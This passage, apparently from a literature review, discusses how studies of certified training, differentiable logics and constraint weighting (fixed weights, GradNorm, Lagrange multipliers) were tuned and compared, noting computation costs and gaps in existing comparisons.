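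The 2026 study of certified training comes closest to a complete protocol. Its researchers tuned every method with one standard procedure, traced Pareto fronts of accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, and repeated the tuning on a validation set. One older method improved by more than one percentage point on both measures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which suggests that earlier work had not tuned it well. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure needs a lot of computation.

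In the 2026 study of differentiable logics by Flinkow and colleagues, training took 3 days and 17 hours and verification took 8 days and 19 hours on one machine, even though the networks were tiny. Trying five values of ρ instead of one would take about two months. Much of the extra time would go to verification, so researchers could first test every network with the same strong attack on validation images, then verify only those on the resulting Pareto front.

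Comparisons between weighting methods can also depend on tuning and on the number of constraints. In an experiment on fairness, Fioretto and colleagues compared learned multipliers with a network whose weights were all fixed at 1.0. They report that the multipliers reduced unfairness as much as the best existing method while losing much less accuracy. But 1.0 is only a default, and a tuned constant might have done as well. *Constrained Deep Networks* found that one Lagrangian method handled several constraints better than a simple penalty but performed about the same when there was only one. A comparison using a single constraint could therefore miss a difference that matters in practice.

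For logical rules, the most direct evidence is still Nandwani and colleagues' 2019 comparison of fixed weights with learned multipliers, which did not use a counterexample search. None of the studies described here compares a tuned constant, GradNorm, the gradient-ratio rule and Lagrange multipliers on the same rule, with the same logic and counterexample search.
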